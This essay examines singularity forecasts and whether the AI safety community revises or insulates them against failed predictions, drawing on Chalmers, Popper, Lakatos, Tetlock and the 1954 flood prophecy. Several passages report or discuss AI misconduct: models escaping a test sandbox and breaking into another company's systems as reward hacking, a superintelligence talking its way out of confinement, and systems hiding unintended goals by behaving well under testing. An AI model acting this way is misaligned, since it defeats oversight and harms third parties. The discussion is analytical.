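# Singularitarian thinking in the AI safety community and how it has responded to evidence

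## What the singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The best-known version goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better successor, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

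Around 2000, a small movement formed among people who expected something like this soon and wanted to act on it. The AI safety community grew partly out of that movement. It includes the researchers, institutes, funders and forum writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members disagree, notably about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Critics say that the community keeps its forecasts after every failed prediction. Judging that charge takes care because people have used the word "singularity" for several different forecasts.

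### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the movement, tried to distinguish the schools of thought about the singularity in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate of *accelerating change*, the view that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to estimate when a technology such as AI will arrive.

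Yudkowsky named the *event horizon* school after the boundary of a black hole, past which nobody outside can see. It belongs to Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who brought the word "singularity" into this debate. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them the future will differ in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (The analogy proves less than it seems to, since a spectator who cannot guess the next move can still guess who will win.)

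I. J. Good proposed the *intelligence explosion*, and Yudkowsky holds the same view. In their view, smarter minds make better tools for making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size until physical limits stop it.

The three core claims can all be true together, but their stronger versions contradict each other. Someone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will do in 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nothing after that arrival is foreseeable. They also contradict Good, who expected progress to be far ahead of the old trend by then. These disagreements are about what happens after superhuman AI arrives, and Vinge himself gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for its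 arrival.

People easily confuse the schools. The journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) makes another distinction, which cuts across the schools, between a singularity of artificial minds, which writers usually treat as a threat, and one in which people enhance their own brains, which they usually treat as a promise. The AI version is the relevant one here.

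The confusion has not gone away. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as a threshold past which the technology can improve itself. Altman had been more guarded in a June 2025 essay. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, that essay spoke only of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and denied that this amounted to a system rewriting its own code unaided. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses the word to mean that AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. Its examples include AI contributions to old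 mathematical problems and a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce.

Those examples mostly show that progress is fast. They fit accelerating change well and are compatible with an intelligence explosion, but they do not establish a self-sustaining loop. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the same objection to Altman's remark, in a comment that Shivam relays: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

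### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the intelligence explosion its most careful statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
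2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each line with "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than most advocates give.

The first premise rests on the assumption that the brain is a kind of machine whose abilities people can eventually match. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. First, if engineers could simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they would have AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to produce it faster. A critic could reject the premise by arguing that the mind does something no machine could copy, or that evolution needed enormous luck. The objection that a machine would not really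 think does not weaken the argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a system that behaves superintelligently will change the world whether or not it is conscious.

Premise 2 depends on the assumption that the first AI will come from what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can readily improve. Not every method qualifies. Simulating a brain more faithfully, for example, does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning does seem to qualify, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or run the process for longer. An opponent who denies the premise outright would have to think that human intelligence is near the upper limit, or that humans can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more so, and neither seems likely.

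Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Chalmers argues for it by induction. The first AI+ builds a system significantly more intelligent than itself, that system does likewise, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is a series in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every generation in that series is still more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, so there is no explosion.

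Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. This is suggestive at best, because comparing two people who face the same problem gives little evidence of whether problems get harder as the easy improvements run out. Thorstad (2022) presses the objection about diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and calls the argument's growth assumptions scientifically implausible. Defenders have since made the mechanism more specific. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. On this account, a software feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion alone might still cause one in combination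 with the others.

A mind that runs twice as fast is not thereby more intelligent, and Chalmers does not count it as such, but speed could have its own explosion. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the series converges after four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speed became infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out the oddity that extrapolating the hardware trend would then imply the trend's own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

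The argument also doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. Any capacity that amplifies itself would do, and Chalmers suggests programming ability. But the argument then has to assume that other important abilities would grow along with that capacity, since programs might become superb at writing programs and remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he leaves the extent open.

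The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the proviso in a commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He complained that when Chalmers presented the argument in a talk, he refused to define his terms and exempted every premise from "anything that may get in the way". Chalmers answers much of this in the printed paper. He defines the terms, though loosely, and restricts defeaters to whatever stops intelligent systems from *using* an ability they have: disasters, unwillingness, or active prevention. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI, which could be a defeater through active prevention. Diminishing returns would instead make premise 3 false, so proponents could not excuse them under the proviso. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is blurry in one place. A shortage of chips or energy could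 count either as bad circumstances or as a sign that the ability was never there.

### What AI safety adds

So far nothing implies danger. A superintelligence might cure diseases and stop there. The case for alarm needs two more premises.

One concern is that very capable systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. Chalmers notes that programmers might write goals directly into a system they code by hand, but can influence the goals of a learned or evolved system only through its starting state, algorithm and rewards. The goals need not be hostile. Chalmers argues that if a superintelligence valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Eden finds that the worry in nearly all serious accounts of the risk is indifference, rather than the malevolence of robots in films.

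Some philosophers would expect greater intelligence to correct the problem because, on a view that goes back to Kant, a fully rational being is also moral. An explosion of intelligence might then bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a mind can have any goals, however rational it is, but he does not claim to be certain. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers doubts that AI systems much more powerful than humans would have much reason to obey, and compares the little protection that human law gives to ants.

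The other premise is that a failure may be irreversible. This follows from what Chalmers says about confinement, though he never states it as a premise. People could study an early system inside a simulated world, but he thinks a superintelligence that communicates with people and wants to get out will get out, if only by persuading someone to release it. The prospects for confining less capable systems are better, and he recommends going slowly enough to examine each generation before it builds the next. Whether people can recover from a mistake therefore depends a good deal on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A takeoff lasting decades would give people many chances to find faults in weaker systems, while one lasting weeks would give them almost none. Even a slow takeoff helps only if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones.

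### Believers, activists and safety researchers

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others, so the labels matter. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explicitly requires a singularitarian to do more than expect a singularity; they must also think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and work towards it. Some people now apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum central to the community. Here it means someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should bring it about or shape it. A few people still openly call themselves singularitarians. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer who prints the label on a business card hopes that many more people will adopt it.

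An AI safety researcher may be none of these things. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, in a comment reported by Shivam, classed this as reward hacking, since the models were still trying to maximise their score, but by means nobody had wanted. A researcher who works on preventing this needs the premise about unintended behaviour, but can be agnostic about AI++ or think it is centuries away. An argument against the intelligence explosion does not make this research pointless, though it does weaken the case of anyone whose alarm depends on a sudden leap to superintelligence.

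### Timing, mechanism and danger

Evidence bears on the forecast differently depending on which part of it is in play.

"Before long" and "soon after" are claims about timing, as are the dates people have attached to the singularity. Chalmers lists several. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. A missed date shows that the date was wrong, but it doesn't rule out the feedback loop, which could still start later. Even so, Chalmers says the long run of failed optimism in AI should make people revise their prior beliefs "in significant ways". In particular, it should lower their trust in whatever method produced the dates. His own retreat from decades to "within centuries" makes the forecast harder to test, because nobody now alive will see it fail. Sceptical forecasts can also fail. Chalmers wrote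 in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and its arrival by 2040 would count against that prediction.

The claims about mechanism are that the method is extendible, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design, and that other abilities rise along with the one that grows explosively. Whether the predicted dates prove right is hardly evidence for or against these claims. A test would be whether AI systems that contribute more to AI research produce correspondingly larger improvements in their successors. Rapid progress alone will not settle this, because more money and more chips could produce the same progress with people still doing the essential work. Figures on how much code AI writes will not settle it either. Shivam reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes over 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, but that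 Anthropic still calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and sees large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to choose.

The forecast's claims about danger are that AI systems will have unintended goals and that failure will be irreversible. The evidence on these claims comes from how systems behave and whether their makers can correct them. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for the first claim. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the victim was able to investigate the intrusion and publish a forensic report. A forecaster could be right about the year superhuman AI arrives and still be wrong about catastrophe, so accurate timing is not evidence of danger.

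## How to tell revision from insulation

A belief is insulated if the people who hold it would keep it at the same strength whatever they observed. Critics say singularity forecasts are insulated in this way. A missed date alone does not settle the question, because scientists also keep theories after a prediction fails, and they are often right to. Judging the charge requires a way to tell a reasonable revision from an evasion. The same test must apply to sceptics, since someone who forecast slow progress can make excuses as easily as someone who forecast an intelligence explosion.

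### Predictions that could fail

The best-known standard is falsifiability, proposed by the philosopher Karl Popper. *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (Popper, 1962), an extract from his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, when admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler were telling him how much their theories could explain. Popper once described to Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child. Popper came to suspect that no behaviour could count against such a theory. For example, if one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save a child, an Adlerian can say that both felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

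Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by comparing a photograph of those stars taken during an eclipse with one taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919, but it might have found none. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He called a theory unscientific if no conceivable event could refute it.

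Whether a forecast can be proved wrong depends largely on its wording. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper on competitions between forecasters, points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A forecast that holds only "all else equal" is also hard to test, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021 was rash, but it was clear enough that anyone could see it had failed.

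The number of predictions a person makes also matters. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, remarks that Ray Kurzweil made so many that it was not hard to get a good number right. Perone's main objection borrows from Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that someone who has found the laws of historical development can predict the course of history. Kurzweil's exponential curves do look like such laws. The objection has less force against I. J. Good's argument, which rests on a proposed mechanism rather than a curve. Perone also says he disputes the predictions' scientific status, not the predictions themselves. This limit is fair because people often have to act on forecasts that are not scientific.

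### Why one failure rarely refutes a theory

Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption after the fact, and he thought that doing so lowered its scientific status. Respectable scientists also do it all the time. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, explained that this is possible because a prediction follows only from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments or the starting conditions. If the prediction fails, we can deduce that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't deduce which.

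When a predicted date for the singularity passes without one, the feedback loop may be unrealistic, or the forecaster may only have misjudged when computers would be powerful enough for it.

Astronomers faced the same choice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit instead. Both repairs were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for a planet in a particular place.

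Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had learned from Popper but came to disagree with him, based a different standard on this. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) observes that every theory faces contrary evidence from the start. Newton could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published. Lakatos says that if Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them give up their theory, some would have been as baffled as any Marxist. He therefore judges whole research programmes over time. A programme has a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to abandon and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Lakatos allows these adjustments and judges them by whether they lead to progress.

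In a progressive programme, the theory leads to the discovery of new facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, supporters only fit the theory to facts they already know. Lakatos's example is Marxism, which he credits with boldly predicting that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure, but in his view the explanations never predicted anything surprising that then came true.

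An extract from Lakatos's 1970 work, *Science as Successful Prediction*, states the formal requirement that a new theory have "corroborated excess empirical content" over the old one. A repaired theory therefore has to predict something that the original did not, and some of its new predictions have to come true.

This is a demanding test, but Lakatos applies it patiently. He allows that new programmes may need decades before they produce anything, and he sees nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating one as long as its supporters keep its record public. Because he sets no time limit, the test is hard to use against an active programme, and singularity forecasters could cite his leniency for a long time. Those who want governments to act now have a weaker case for decades of leniency, although they could reply that the stakes justify acting on a modest probability.

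### The same standard in numbers

For judging how confident to be in a programme that is still unproven, probability theory is more useful than Lakatos, who says little about it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to the theory that progress in AI research will speed up further AI research. They put the chance of a measurable speed-up in research by an agreed date at 70% if the theory is true and 20% if it is false, because something else might cause a speed-up.

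The chance that the theory is true and the speed-up appears is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The chance that the theory is false and the speed-up appears anyway is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The forecaster therefore has a 40% chance of seeing a speed-up, and if they see it, their belief in the theory should rise to 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%. If the date passes without one, their belief should fall to (0.4 × 0.3) / 0.60 = 20%.

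The average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which is where the forecaster began. This holds for any numbers, so nobody can reasonably expect to end up more convinced whichever way the evidence falls. Someone who would count a speed-up in favour of the theory must count its absence against it. Adler's followers broke this rule by treating every possible case as support.

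The result depends heavily on the 70% and the 20%, and much of the argument about AI evidence is over numbers like these. A sceptic who thinks extra money and chips would probably have produced the speed-up anyway may replace the 20% with 60%. Seeing the speed-up then raises belief only from 40% to about 44%. Either figure might be reasonable, but people should choose one before they see the result.

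### When a deadline passes

In a second example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an event will ever happen, and puts half of that chance before a certain date. The forecast is therefore 30% before the date, 30% after it and 40% never. When the date passes without the event, only the last two possibilities remain. They add up to 70%, so the chance that the event will ever happen is now 30/70, or about 43%.

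The expected date should also move later. At the start, the forecaster thought that the event, if it came at all, was as likely to come before the date as after it. Now that the date has passed without the event, only later dates are possible. A forecaster who postpones the event and becomes less sure of it is therefore updating correctly, and critics are wrong to treat every later date as an evasion.

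A forecaster who postpones the event and still says 60% needs new evidence to justify it. Getting back from 43% to 60% requires evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, and rapid progress during the same years might qualify. Each further miss makes 60% harder to justify. If the forecaster always puts half of the remaining chance before the next deadline, then without new evidence their belief should drop to about 27% after a second miss and 16% after a third. Staying at 60% through all three misses would require evidence that is eight times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not.

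How far belief should fall after a missed date depends on how much of the probability lay before that date. If the forecaster had put only a tenth of the 60% there, the miss would lower their belief to about 57%. A forecast that gives a single year without a probability doesn't show this, so both sides can argue later about how bad the miss was. The same question arises for every forecast whose dates move, including the AI 2027 scenario.

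Extreme confidence can also make revision look much like insulation. Someone who is 95% sure an event will happen, and puts half of that probability before a given date, should fall only to about 90% if the date passes without it. The change is easier to see in the probability that the event never happens, which nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%.

### How experts explain their misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts actually do when they turn out to be wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reviews the 2005 book in which Tetlock reported the work. He asked a range of experts to predict future events and continued for almost 20 years, so that he could see how the predictions turned out. The experts did badly, and simple algorithms beat them. (People who were not experts did worse still.)

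Part of the project tested whether experts changed their minds as much as they should. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, Tetlock measured this against Bayesian updating, the kind of arithmetic used in the speed-up example. Experts estimated beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those estimates determined how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known. Experts whose forecasts failed generally changed their minds less than they should have by their own estimates.

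Some forecasters whose predictions failed said only their timing was off and the event would still happen. Others said they were almost right, because it had nearly happened, or that they had been unlucky. *Forecasting Tournaments* treats the timing and near-miss excuses as classic defences of a belief system, which any forecaster can use when a prediction fails.

These excuses are useful because any of them can be true. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly say that it had been close. The excuse becomes suspicious when forecasters use it only for predictions they got wrong. A forecaster who was right by one percentage point should be just as ready to say that they were almost wrong. "Just off on timing" is acceptable if the forecaster's confidence falls roughly as much as the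 passed-deadline arithmetic requires.

Tetlock's best forecasters were what he called foxes, people who draw on many ideas, tolerate counterarguments and hedge their predictions. Hedgehogs interpret events through one big idea. The intelligence explosion is one such idea, and so is the view that every AI boom ends in disappointment. Tetlock's result is a reason to be wary of forecasters who rely on either one alone, but it is not evidence that either idea is false.

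### Defences built into a belief

Making excuses after a failure is only one way to protect a theory. Popper says that people can "immunize" any theory against criticism, a word he credits to the philosopher Hans Albert (quoted in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021). In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish arguments that defenders bring in from outside (immunizing strategies) from protective features of the belief itself (epistemic defence mechanisms). Freud's theory of repression is arguably an example of such a feature. If childhood trauma is supposed to cause adult neurosis and a neurotic patient remembers no trauma, an analyst can conclude that the patient has repressed it.

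*Here be Dragons* (Boudry 2011), a doctoral thesis that includes the article, lists five types. Equivocation, or the moving target, matters most for the singularity. Defenders advance a bold claim, retreat to a modest one under criticism, and return to the bold one afterwards. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this "motte and bailey", after a castle whose occupants use the open land but retreat to the tower when attacked. Because "singularity" has several meanings, people can do this without noticing. Someone might announce a runaway feedback loop and then, under questioning, defend only the claim that progress is fast. Sceptics also move the target when they treat a task as a test of real intelligence and then stop doing so once a machine can do it.

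Invisible escape clauses are conditions that excuse a failure but that nobody can check. Massimo Pigliucci accused David Chalmers of something similar over the proviso "absent defeaters", and Chalmers gave the right kind of answer by restricting what counts as a defeater. The remaining types are postdiction, in which people explain events afterwards, often by causes nobody can observe; changing the rules of play, in which they dispute the standards of argument; and conspiracy thinking, in which they can treat missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up. Popper noticed something similar to conspiracy thinking among the Marxists he knew, who attributed disbelief to class interest.

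Real conspirators do hide evidence, though, so some true theories imply that there will be little to see. Similarly, an AI system with goals that its makers did not intend might behave well while people were testing it. Critics have accused Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of making a case for AI doom that no observation could test. If good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the system has hidden goals, observing it should not make anyone more or less confident that the system has them. People who fear hidden goals may therefore keep their belief after seeing good behaviour, but they cannot count it as support, and their case has to rest on other evidence.

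### The flood of 1954

People who accuse a movement of ignoring failed predictions often have in mind a story from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

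No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message: her group had spread so much light that the world would be spared. According to the book, members who had turned reporters away now contacted the press, and the committed believers kept their faith. Festinger and his colleagues had predicted this, arguing that when events contradict a belief in which people have invested heavily, and fellow believers support them, they seek converts to reassure themselves. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance.

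*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute almost all of this. The group had been seeking converts for months. *When Prophecy Fails* says that no publication printed an August letter from Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's chief followers, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Before the flood was due, Festinger and Schachter themselves noted that members were "pounding" five teenage visitors to accept that they would be saved.

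The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the world being spared, the most famous rationalisation in the study. The group soon dissolved, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up. The 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defence of the prophecy.

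Kelly also reports that researchers who followed other groups after failed prophecies mostly did not find the surge in recruitment that Festinger's theory predicts. He suspects that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to study than defunct ones. If he is right, the 1954 case gives no reason to presume that disappointed AI forecasters will become more committed to their views.

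Kelly's evidence is less clear on what the believers gave up. He found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, and they and Martin went on believing in alien contact. Kelly does not count this as persistence, because Festinger and his colleagues had judged other sects by their specific claims, not their wider religion. In Lakatos's terms, however, the believers kept the hard core and gave up only the dated prediction. The same ambiguity affects AI forecasts. When a person drops the year 2021 but still expects an intelligence explosion, defenders can accurately say that the forecast was abandoned, and critics that the theory was kept.

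Kelly's article matters more directly to the AI safety community because Yudkowsky relied on the 1956 book in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", as a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out. He argued that doubters leave first after a failure, so the group that remains is more extreme. That can happen regardless of what took place in 1954. If five people are 90% sure and five are 50% sure, their average is 70%. When the less certain five leave, the average rises to 90% although nobody has changed their mind. A contributor to the discussion also finds it ironic that, in Kelly's account, the psychologists responded to a failed prediction by promoting their theory harder. The parallel is loose, because Martin's followers could all see that there was no flood, whereas readers of the book could not see the researchers' notes.

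### Four questions

Readers can apply these standards to a particular forecast, whether it comes from a believer or a sceptic, by asking four questions. The questions test how people treat a belief, not whether it is true. Martin, for example, does fairly well on them if Kelly is right, even though the flood she predicted never came.

1. Did the forecaster state the prediction in advance? A public record with a date and a probability is best. It should include the forecasts that failed, because a list of successes means little without them.

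2. Could the prediction have failed? There has to be some possible observation that is less likely if the theory is true than if it is false. A forecaster who cannot name one may still be right, but no result can count in the theory's favour.

3. Did confidence change? The fall should be roughly as large as the forecaster's own earlier probabilities imply. This means following the same people over time, since a group's average can move simply because members leave or join. If confidence did not fall, the forecaster should be able to point to new evidence that made up the difference.

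4. Did the repair predict anything new? An explanation that covers only the failure it was invented for adds nothing. New predictions are not enough either, because some of them have to come true. After the flood failed to arrive, Martin's group announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope for the aliens then, and the aliens did not come.

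## From a mathematician's argument to an activist movement, 1965 to 2000

I. J. Good's 1965 paper introduced the intelligence explosion and gave a date for part of the forecast, so that part could turn out to be wrong. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, and he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once someone built one. He was less certain that this would happen soon. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes him as saying it was "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

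The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good's phrase "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%, so it is hard to say how wrong his forecast was.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, began speaking about the singularity in the 1980s. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a simple model fails and a more complicated one must replace it. He later stressed that he never meant anything would become infinite.

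In a 1993 essay written for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the change to come between 2005 and 2030 and to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps taking only a month or two, or even a day or two.

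Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, and no superhuman intelligence existed. He had predicted only that the means to create one would exist, so a defender could say that the chips and learning methods of 2023 were enough and nobody had yet used them well. That claim is hard to check. His longer window runs until 2030.

Vinge was also less sure than these dates suggest. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he ranked the outcomes he would bet on, while calling such bets foolish. His first choice was a very fast takeoff through many small networked processors. His second was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of very large systems.

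### The Extropians

Many of the people who took Vinge seriously in the 1990s met on the email list of the Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts. Two graduate students with no money had started the Extropy Institute, as one of them recalls in Roots of Progress. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper The Observer (McClellan, 1995), called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". They wanted to live forever, travel through space and time, and privatise the oceans and the air. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends ten books to beginners, including Richard Dawkins on evolution, David Friedman on doing without government, and *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler proposed nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom.

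Drexler was on the list, along with Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who both later figured in the early history of Bitcoin. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite human lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Neither exists in 2026, although such a forecast is wrong only if its predicted date has passed.

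Some Extropians distrusted dated forecasts from the start. In *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, Sullivan (1996) reminded list members that even Moore's law, which describes the regular doubling of the number of elements on a chip, originally gave a doubling time of twelve months, not eighteen. He also pointed them to a 1961 article by G. Harry Stine that already contained many of the ideas behind the singularity. Another member observed in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* that anyone who extrapolated the top speed of human travel from about 1970 would have predicted people at Jupiter by 2000.

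In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Alexander Chislenko explained why such curves mislead. Forecasters had been excited first by population growth and then by energy use, both of which had slowed, and had moved on to the expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is growing fastest at the time, and forget that they were just as excited about something else before. He had once worked out with his young son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. This objection applies to any forecast that rests on a trend alone, including later ones about AI, but it does not apply to Good's feedback loop.

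### Hanson's challenge to Vinge

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine the feedback loop itself. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity wandered so much that nobody stayed on one claim long enough to test it, so he invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's version. Good, Drexler, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. Thirteen others did, Vinge replied to each, and the Extropians list then debated the matter for two weeks.

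Hanson's comment challenged the assumption that smarter machines will make still smarter ones *faster*. Enthusiasts picture an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, he wrote, and assume that the task stays equally hard each time. A simple example, not Hanson's, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first step takes a month, and being 1% smarter lets the engineer work 1% faster. If every step is equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and an infinite number of steps would take 101 months. If each step is 1% harder than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and the engineer improves by about 13% a year indefinitely, without an explosion. If each step is 2% harder than the last, progress slows down.

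Hanson thought the steps do get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century, with no sign of acceleration. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up. He also argued that if faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, the economy gets bigger once but doesn't necessarily grow faster afterward.

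Vinge briefly defended his timing by arguing that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, so progress might look almost vertical from a human point of view. Hanson replied on the list that growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years without brains getting any faster, and that computers had become enormously faster in the past century with little effect on growth. Finney suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, but would dominate it in a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might only double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. So even Hanson, the sceptic in this exchange, was considering growth of 41% a year, more than ten times the usual rate for the world economy, which most economists would have thought absurd.

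Max More, who led the Extropians, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but saw no reason to expect it to improve itself quickly, since humans already had that level of intelligence and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. He thought a superintelligence would also need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved.

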